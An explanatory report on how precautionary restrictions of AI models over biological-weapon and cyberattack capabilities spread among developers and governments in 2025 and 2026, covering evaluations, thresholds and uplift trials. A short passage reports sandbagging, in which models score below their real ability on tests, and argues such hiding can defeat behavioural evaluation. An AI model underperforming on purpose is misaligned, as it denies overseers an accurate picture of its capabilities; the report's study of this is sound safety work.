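# How cautious capability findings spread across AI developers, auditors and regulators

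## What is a cautious capability finding?

Before releasing a powerful AI model, the leading AI companies test it for abilities that could help someone do great harm, above all making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. The tests may show that the model has such an ability, or that it falls too far short to be a concern, or they may be inconclusive. A cautious capability finding, or cautious finding for short, is a developer's decision to treat a model as dangerous and restrict it because inconclusive tests cannot rule the danger out.

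Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a cautious finding about biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind also released models with extra protections against that danger in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts. In August 2026 OpenAI made a cautious finding about cyberattacks. When restrictions arrive this close together, one company may have prompted the others, but they may also have been responding to similar test results or obeying an order.

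### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. Carter Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, that such a test has to specify the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and which bottleneck the model removes. For example, a model's explanation of uranium enrichment is impressive, but it hardly brings a person without centrifuges any closer to a bomb. The important measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it.

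OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests its models. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. These tests measure proxies, or stand-ins, for a dangerous ability, such as answering questions on how to troubleshoot a laboratory process. For each proxy, the company sets in advance a score that would be cause for concern. If the results are unclear, it can order slower "deep dives" with human experts, outside testers or laboratory studies. Testers also try to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. They use the model's highest settings, a variant that seldom refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps), because a determined attacker would try to do the same.

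The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls these promises if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, and it will delay the model if it does not. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a very similar threshold, which is significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattack is much more demanding. The model must find and exploit unknown flaws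 in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse or theft of a model. Anthropic's safeguards for biological risk include classifiers (separate AI filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs), exemptions for trusted users, paid searches for ways around the filters, and security controls against theft of the model. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. OpenAI began rewriting these rules in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it had applied the 2025 definitions to its cyber finding earlier that month.

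### Shown, ruled out, or neither

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reads the test results and can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs more research. Any testing programme similarly ends by showing a capability, ruling it out, or doing neither, which is an open verdict. A cautious finding is a decision about what to do with an open verdict.

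On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in its model Astra. On 1 September, 25 days later, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the threshold had been met, after expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra did have the ability that OpenAI had been cautious about, but the first announcement could have been a false alarm, a restriction placed on a model that lacks the feared capability. On 7 August, nobody outside OpenAI could have known which it was, and probably nobody inside could either.

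Open verdicts are common partly because failure in a test is weaker evidence than success. A working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers, with these tools and this much time, could not get the model to succeed. OpenAI therefore treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The shortfall can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain multi-step tasks much more than changing the model version did. Bengio and colleagues also report experiments in which models scored below their real ability, a pattern known as sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a model can exactly reproduce the behaviour of one that lacks an ability, in which case behavioural tests give no upper bound unless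 the model cooperates.

Taken strictly, that would mean no test ever rules anything out. In practice, developers have been able to rule out some dangers because weak models fail easy tests. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses cannot coach an amateur through building one. Karnofsky foresaw in 2024 that this would stop working once models passed the easy tests. Passing gives no reassurance, but it doesn't clearly show danger either, because answering questions about a weapon is much easier than making one.

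This has happened in biology. In explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity": its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not strongly support the claim that the risk is high either. Karnofsky's answer was the "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. The task has to be harmless because a study of actual weapon production could violate national security law or the weapons conventions, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

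*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and half had the internet plus leading AI models with the safety filters off. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the others, but only nine people finished in total, which is too few to rule out that the models help. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success. Although the trial was expensive and careful, its result was close to inconclusive.

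Computer-based tasks give quite different results. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The findings are compatible, because only one of the studies involved physical lab work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates "knowledge-based uplift" from "real uplift" for this reason. A threshold about weapons concerns real uplift, but most of the strong evidence is about knowledge. The evidence also goes out of date. Hong and colleagues tested the models of mid-2025 and published in February 2026, and Anthropic complains that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Cyberattack capability is easier to establish, because testers can have a model attack real software and see whether the attack works,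 which is presumably why the question about Astra was settled in weeks.

### Why restrict on an open verdict, and who pays

Cautious findings come partly from how companies wrote their rules. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stronger safeguards were in place. A model close to a threshold, with nobody sure which side it was on, did not meet the first condition. Because safety had to be shown, doubt led to safeguards. OpenAI promised to begin work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that treats doubt differently. Under that policy, a failure to rule out a hazardous ability leads to deeper tests with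 more elicitation, and only those tests decide whether the model has met the threshold.

The argument for these rules depends on the stakes. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage. Safeguards that cut the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points are worth $100 million, even if the model is probably harmless. But Karnofsky also counts delayed or lost beneficial uses as a cost of the safeguards, and for a popular general-purpose model that cost could be large too.

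OpenAI warned users that the Astra safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no obvious link to security. It also planned to release the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers before other defenders. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. Anthropic, by contrast, describes the cost to the company of its biology safeguards as reasonable. In a false alarm, users and developers bear the burden, whatever its size, and get no protection in return.

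### Who can see the evidence

The developer sees nearly everything: the training data, the full results, the unreleased model, the variant that does not refuse.

An external evaluator is a private or public body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's tests. METR is private, while the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public. The developer largely decides what they can see. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI brings in third parties when it judges that a model warrants deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible". Anthropic now promises outside reviewers full or nearly full access to its risk reports, but only in certain circumstances.

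Regulators can require developers to provide information that evaluators can only ask for. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) note in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, can request information about the riskiest general-purpose models, evaluate them, and restrict them if necessary. California's law relies on disclosure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements. Officials can learn from such a document how the company makes decisions, but not the results for a particular model.

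Rival developers see the least evidence. They get the announcement and whatever test results the company chooses to publish, with redactions. Economists' theory of informational cascades predicts that people in this position will follow a decision they cannot check.

### Cascade, common cause or command

When one developer restricts a model and others then restrict theirs, there are three possible explanations. In a cascade, the later developers restrict partly because the earlier one did. In a common cause, each has seen the same evidence and would have acted alone. In a command, someone with authority has told them to restrict. The explanation affects how much the later restrictions prove. Restrictions by five companies provide roughly five pieces of evidence, though overlapping ones, if each company tested for a danger and failed to rule it out, but only one if four of them followed the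 first.

Command is usually the easiest to recognise. Riegler and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards. Anthropic argued publicly that other available models could find the same software flaws, and its compliance is no evidence that it shared the government's view of the danger. By contrast, a White House official says in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of Astra's delay.

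It is much harder to tell whether similar findings come from a cascade, in which companies influence one another, or from a common cause. The leading companies build similarly capable models at similar times and test them in similar ways, so they should become unable to rule out a danger at about the same time even if they never read each other's announcements. Four kinds of observation help distinguish the two explanations.

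| Observation | Cascade | Common cause | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Later actors move soon after the first announcement, however capable their own models are | Each actor moves when its own model nears the threshold | Actors move when the order arrives and may relax when it ends |
| Stated reasons | They cite the earlier decision | They cite their own results | They cite a legal duty |
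| Earlier preparations | Work on safeguards starts after the first announcement | Thresholds, tests and filters predate it | Preparations may be absent |
| New tests | Few, or only after the decision | Own results come before the decision | Tests may follow, as a condition of lifting the order |

None of these is decisive alone. Timing is weak evidence, for the reason just given. Stated reasons come from companies that would rather present a decision as their own judgement than as imitation. Preparations are evidence against simple copying, since a company that spent months building filters before its rival's announcement was not responding to that announcement, but a company can copy the preparations too. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 framework that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and Anthropic claims credit for the "broadly similar" frameworks that OpenAI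 and Google DeepMind adopted within months of its first policy in 2023. A developer could therefore copy a threshold one year and, two years later, honestly conclude from its own evidence that a model triggers it.

New tests are the strongest evidence of whether a developer followed another's lead, provided they could have come out either way. A rival that tests its model, finds it far below the threshold and restricts it anyway has probably followed another developer. If the rival's tests are inconclusive, the other developer's announcement may only have sped up its decision, and the question is whether it would have restricted the model without that announcement.

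## Did one company's biology finding in 2025 lead others to follow?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a new model with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Most of the evidence points to a common cause. The three companies had models of similar ability, had begun preparing well before they acted, and ran many of the same tests. Anthropic's example may have made the other two more willing to act on borderline results, and nothing they published excludes that.

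### The sequence

Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model, Claude Opus 4, before it had the model to test. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it would do so even if it had not established that the protections were necessary. It had released the predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under its standard protections because that model was far enough below the weapons threshold. But it had seen some improvement on biology tasks and expected later models to come close to the threshold. It also wanted the stronger protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them.

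Anthropic calls the stronger protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include filters that at first covered only biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them and might be caught first.

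In May, Opus 4 became the first model under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them and might remove them if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the standard protections.

OpenAI came next. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, predicted that the company's coming models would reach the "High" level in biology. Existing models such as o3 were still below that level, but OpenAI had already given them early versions of the planned safeguards, including monitors that block suspicious biological requests and training to withhold step-by-step detail. OpenAI explained that it would be wrong to wait for a biological incident before deciding how much protection was enough.

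OpenAI released the first of those models, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July. It could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat the model as High even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

On 1 August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had set off Google's early warning alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google sets an alert below each of its capability thresholds to signal that a model may be getting close. Google needed more study to say whether Deep Think had reached the threshold itself. In the meantime, it released the model with filters, usage monitoring and powers to close abusive accounts.

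Much less evidence is available for Meta and xAI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists only Anthropic as having reported a trial measuring how much its model helped people. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had reported none, but neither had OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the lack of a reported trial does not show that a company took no precautions. By April 2026, xAI was assessing its models for help with chemical and biological weapons under its own framework, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

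### How strong was the evidence?

For Opus 4, Anthropic concentrated on tests that could rule danger out, which are easier to run than tests that could prove it.

Anthropic's most direct evidence was an uplift trial described in the system card for Opus 4, its published account of how it tested the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired from outside the company, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (1.70 times the control score), and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% (2.53 times).

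Anthropic's threat analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at a 2.8-fold gain, and Opus 4 was under it. The company judged the result too close to the limit to count as a pass, which seems fair with groups this small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have meant a 2.86-fold gain. However, every participant made critical failures, and the trial had little power to show that the model was dangerous. Anthropic had said that a fivefold gain would create significant additional risk, but even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold gain over the control group's 25%.

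The other results were mixed. Anthropic gave Opus 4 two long virology tasks to complete alone. A score below 50% would have ruled out the ability, and one above 80% would have suggested it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Yet it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for concern was 27, and two earlier Claude models had managed 18. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 was different in kind from any model they had tried before.

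Anthropic did not rely on scores alone. Sonnet 4 also scored between the two marks on both long tasks, with 55% and 63.5%, but Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold. In June, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how well tests of this kind capture an amateur's chances of developing a weapon. Anthropic had already acknowledged that written plans were a much weaker proxy for a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill.

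OpenAI had weaker evidence of ChatGPT agent's biology capabilities. On 350 virology questions, the model scored no higher than its predecessors. On 108 questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures, it beat every earlier OpenAI model but scored below the median expert, who got 42%. (OpenAI had once reported 43% for o3 on this test, but lowered the figure after doing more to exclude answers the model could have found online.) The clearest gain was on ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature, chosen by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the model for OpenAI. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

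That comparison overstates the newer model's advantage, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that suited a model built for searching. This was a sensible way to look for new abilities but a poor way to measure how large they were. ChatGPT agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions chosen because o3 usually failed them. It scored lower than o3 on two other SecureBio question sets, apparently because the product had changed during testing and started answering after a few seconds of reasoning.

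Human judgements were more worrying. SecureBio's testers thought the model's skill at combining many sources would be particularly useful to someone malicious. OpenAI also invited seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but that a beginner would still need practical skill and critical judgement, because the model made errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

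OpenAI based its decision on the cumulative effect of recent improvements that each looked minor. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and enough minor improvements would push a model over that threshold. The argument is partly sound, because a company that waits for a dramatic jump may never see one. But it would justify restricting almost any model that came next, and it gives no reason to draw the line at this one.

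Google also relied on experts. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on all the multiple-choice tests and often gave more detailed answers to open questions, but it did not consistently get through every difficult step. Fifteen experts, eight from Google and seven from outside, then worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated how much it would help. They thought it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google names this exercise, together with the model's general ability, as the main reason for the alert. Interim results from outside testers were more mixed, and the model occasionally made errors that only an expert would notice.

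### Copying or common evidence?

The test results were mixed, so each company had to make a judgement. A rival's example can influence such a judgement even when all the test results are the company's own.

The documents contain no direct evidence that Anthropic's decision led other companies to follow. Neither OpenAI's June forecast nor Google's model card mentions it, and OpenAI does not refer to it when explaining why it classified ChatGPT agent as High. Google's card names competitors' models only to compare benchmark scores. These omissions are only weak evidence against copying. All three companies called their decisions precautionary, and Anthropic and Google both said they could not rule out that the threshold had been reached, but such language was already common in the field. Anthropic did hope others would imitate its safeguards, which it published partly to help others in the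 industry "attempting to implement similar protections".

The timing is more informative, because OpenAI and Google both acted when they had something new to release, as expected if their decisions had a common cause. OpenAI still classed o3 as below High on 18 June, weeks after Anthropic had acted. If it had been following Anthropic, it could have reclassified o3, which was already in wide use and, by OpenAI's later account, close to the High threshold, but it waited for a more capable model. Google also had an obvious candidate in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it raised the alert for Deep Think, which it tested in full because of "exceptional differences" from the earlier model.

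Much of the preparation also predated Anthropic's announcement. Google had published its framework in May 2024 and updated it in February 2025. When Deep Think came out, Google's security already met the level the framework requires at the biological threshold. Google had also raised the same kind of alert about cyberattacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI wrote in June that it had spent two years tracking what its models could do and working to reduce the risks. Public evidence was growing too. METR (2026) recalls that in early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

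The companies also had many of the same tests and testers.

| Test or tester | Anthropic, for Opus 4 | OpenAI, for ChatGPT agent | Google, for Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | Version in which the model must pick every correct answer | 350 troubleshooting questions | Earlier version with a single correct answer |
| LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions from the research group FutureHouse | Four multiple-choice sets | 108 protocol questions, rewritten to need a written answer | Three sets |
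| SecureBio's staff | Helped to build the long virology tasks | Eight people tested the model | Outside testers not named |
| Signature Science, a national security contractor | Helped to build the long virology tasks | Ran expert tests on novel threats | Outside testers not named |

Anthropic says that SecureBio's virology test reached the major developers through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they use to share safety information. The Forum also organised a meeting of experts that Anthropic drew on to work out how someone might misuse a model. The US and UK government institutes tested Opus 4 before release, and OpenAI described both as close partners. So the companies shared test questions and advisers, and probably some assumptions about how an attack would go.

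The three companies' use of shared tests weakens the case that one company's finding led the others to follow. But if the virology questions exaggerate what a novice could do with a model's help, they would have misled all three companies.

The shared tests also don't explain why the restrictions began in May. By then the virology test had stopped distinguishing between models. Anthropic considered it saturated because even Sonnet 3.7, released under standard protections, beat the expert average of 22.1%. OpenAI found that every model it compared, including the older GPT-4o, beat the human average on its version of the test. If passing this test had been enough to trigger the restrictions, they should have come sooner. The main changes in 2025 were in the opinions of the experts who worked with the new models and in the readiness of the safeguards.

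Anthropic's decision may still have influenced other developers, most plausibly OpenAI, where the measured increase in capability from o3 to ChatGPT agent was small. But a month before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had predicted that it would soon reach High, and it had already built much of what it would need. It would probably have applied the label within a release or two whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic's decision may have brought the date forward and made the commercial cost easier to accept, since a competitor was already bearing it.

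### What became of the findings

Within four months, Google withdrew the doubt that had led it to restrict Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) says that later analysis "confirmed" that Deep Think had not reached the threshold.

Google had meanwhile changed the threshold. Under the version in force in August, a model reached it if it could significantly help a poorly resourced actor and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Under the new version, introduced with the framework's September revision, the help must lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale in a set of reference scenarios. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened its definitions to pick out the most critical threats. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not even set off the alert, although it did better than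 Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about equally well on the virology questions. Better evidence and the new definition both contributed to that result, but Google does not say how much each mattered.

Google still kept the safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, even though the model was below the alert threshold. Similar doubts returned in the autumn of 2026. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety summary for that model "cannot rule out various thresholds".

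Anthropic had reserved the right to return Opus 4 to standard protections, but for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, it ran tests meant to rule out the next level up, ASL-4, at which a model could substantially help a state weapons programme. A later Anthropic system card lists an uplift trial and expert testing for the same level. OpenAI extended its caution to GPT-5, which it also labelled potentially high-risk, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reported in September 2026 that all three companies were strengthening their biological testing and access controls, and that each had a programme for vetting people who wanted advanced capabilities.

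### What the trials with novices found

Google's November report drew on early results from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, described in the previous section. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, so it was under way when OpenAI and Google made their decisions. The participants who had AI could use Opus 4, which Anthropic had just restricted, without its filters. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

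A computer assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the group with only the internet. Most were undergraduates. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions, without instructions or teaching beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each person was in. Almost nobody in either group completed the core sequence, and the group with models did no better.

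The models did help with parts of the work. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, that group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use for a harder task, and novices could not tell that the answers were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells.

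Almost everyone had expected a larger effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core sequence. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The respondents forecast lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group and about five times the rate for the group with models. The people whose judgement the companies relied on in 2025 came from the same professions, so they may well have overestimated the models too.

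Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The upper limit of the researchers' estimate for a typical task was a 2.62-fold gain, below the 2.8-fold gain that Anthropic had considered acceptable. But Anthropic's figure covered the whole route to a weapon, and the trial skipped parts of it by giving people a working laboratory and a stock of materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since a determined attacker might have better tools and more practice with AI.

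Zhang's computer-based trial shows why the companies' tests looked so alarming. On SecureBio's virology questions, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet. Anthropic cites an expert average of 22.1%, so if the scoring was the same, novices with models outscored virologists. All three companies had used this test in some form, but most of the advantage it measures did not carry over to the laboratory. On this evidence, the 2025 restrictions were probably more cautious than they needed to be, though the laboratory trial was too small to show that they were unnecessary.

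Later models may be different. Anthropic repeated its planning trials as its models improved, and in 2026 it ran one on virology with Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's summary of the system card, average scores ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% for people using the model as an agent. Participants with Mythos Preview still made 4.3 critical failures on average, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6.

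## How did the 2026 cyberattack finding travel from one developer to its rivals and to governments?

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, mainly because its tests showed that the model was very good at breaking into software. A week later, OpenAI limited access to a security model to vetted users, mostly for reasons of its own. By June, the Trump administration, alarmed partly by Anthropic's warnings, was using orders and requests to influence who could use new models from both companies.

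| Date in 2026 | Step | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to selected defenders | Its own tests |
| 14 April | OpenAI gives GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security workers | Common cause, though Mythos may have affected the timing |
| Spring | US financial authorities call in the banks | Spread of a warning, with no new restriction |
| 2 June | President Trump orders a voluntary vetting scheme | Partly a cascade from Anthropic's warning |
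| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Command |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol | Command, in the form of a request |
| 26 June to 1 July | The government eases its limits on Anthropic | End of the command, after negotiation |

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and its security researchers spent about a month testing the model on real software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it cost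 less than $20,000.

Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also ran their models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 never got past the third level. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Users did not seem to need expertise. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

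Anthropic reported the limits of these tests in its *System Card* (2026) for the model. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, and nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the simulation had no active defences. The model failed in a simulation of an industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute also concluded that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

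Anthropic had settled most of its doubts about the capability, so its caution was about the consequences of a release rather than the finding itself. The tests had shown a dangerous ability. In a May follow-up, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had worried most about the model's capacity to combine flaws into complete attacks. The tests could not show how much damage people would do with the model if Anthropic released it. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they had from earlier bug-finding tools, but thought attackers could come out ahead in the short run if companies released such models carelessly.

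Anthropic noted in the system card that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require the restriction. In contrast, it had made its decision on Opus 4 a year earlier with a written threshold in mind. A rival deciding whether its own model needed the same treatment had no published threshold to compare it against. It also could not check most of the evidence, because over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. For some of these flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints that would let it prove later that it had known about them in April.

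Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, so it let more than 40 organisations use the model to scan and secure their own code and open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined an initiative called Project Glasswing. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected other companies to release similarly powerful models in six to 18 months. Graham also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to release this version generally.

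A well-known precedent is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. OpenAI at first published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 clearly wrote fluent text, but the harm OpenAI feared was conjecture, whereas Anthropic had working exploits in 2026. OpenAI's caution also did not stop two computer science graduates from publishing their own replica of the full model in August 2019, before OpenAI released the original.

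### Was OpenAI following Anthropic?

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April 2026, a week after Mythos Preview. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) thought it looked like OpenAI's answer to Mythos, and the timing is consistent with that.

However, OpenAI had announced the programme through which it offered the model two months earlier, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026). People could verify their identity and then use OpenAI's models for security work that the ordinary safeguards might interrupt, and security teams could apply for more permissive models. OpenAI had its own reason to start the programme then. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High for cyberattack. It then had to add safeguards, including automated monitors that sent suspicious requests to an older, weaker model. Since such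 monitors also catch people doing honest security work, OpenAI needed a way to let those people through.

The April restriction also differed from Anthropic's in scope. Anthropic kept an entire model from the public, while OpenAI left GPT-5.4 on general release and restricted a variant that it had trained to refuse less and to help analyse software without the source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said its safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be good enough for stronger future models. It planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It also thought it wrong to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of a hand-picked list of partners, though OpenAI did not mention Anthropic.

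OpenAI had therefore not accepted Anthropic's conclusion that a very capable model should be withheld from the public. It released GPT-5.5 later in April and on 7 May began a limited preview of a permissive variant, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI was again offering a guarded model to everyone and a less guarded one to people it had vetted.

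Mythos may still have affected the timing and the publicity. On the day of Anthropic's launch, a source told Axios that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model and would offer it only through the existing programme. OpenAI therefore cannot have built that model in response to the launch, but journalists had been writing about Mythos before then, so OpenAI could have decided to restrict the release with its rival in mind. OpenAI said it was preparing for much more capable models over the next few months. Most plausibly, OpenAI would have offered something like GPT-5.4-Cyber that spring anyway, and Anthropic's announcement gave it a good reason to do so promptly and on a larger scale.

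Anthropic then moved towards OpenAI's arrangement. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to the defenders who already had Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, Anthropic was also working on a formal trusted-access programme, after organisations had lobbied it for access for two months. The companies also had a commercial reason to converge, because vetted access lets them sell a capability they consider too risky to sell to everyone. Two companies with similar models and customers could arrive at that arrangement separately.

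### From a warning to an executive order

Axios reported that by the day of the April launch, Anthropic had also taken its warning to the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks. US financial authorities called in the banks that spring, which spread the concern to a new group without limiting anyone's use of a model.

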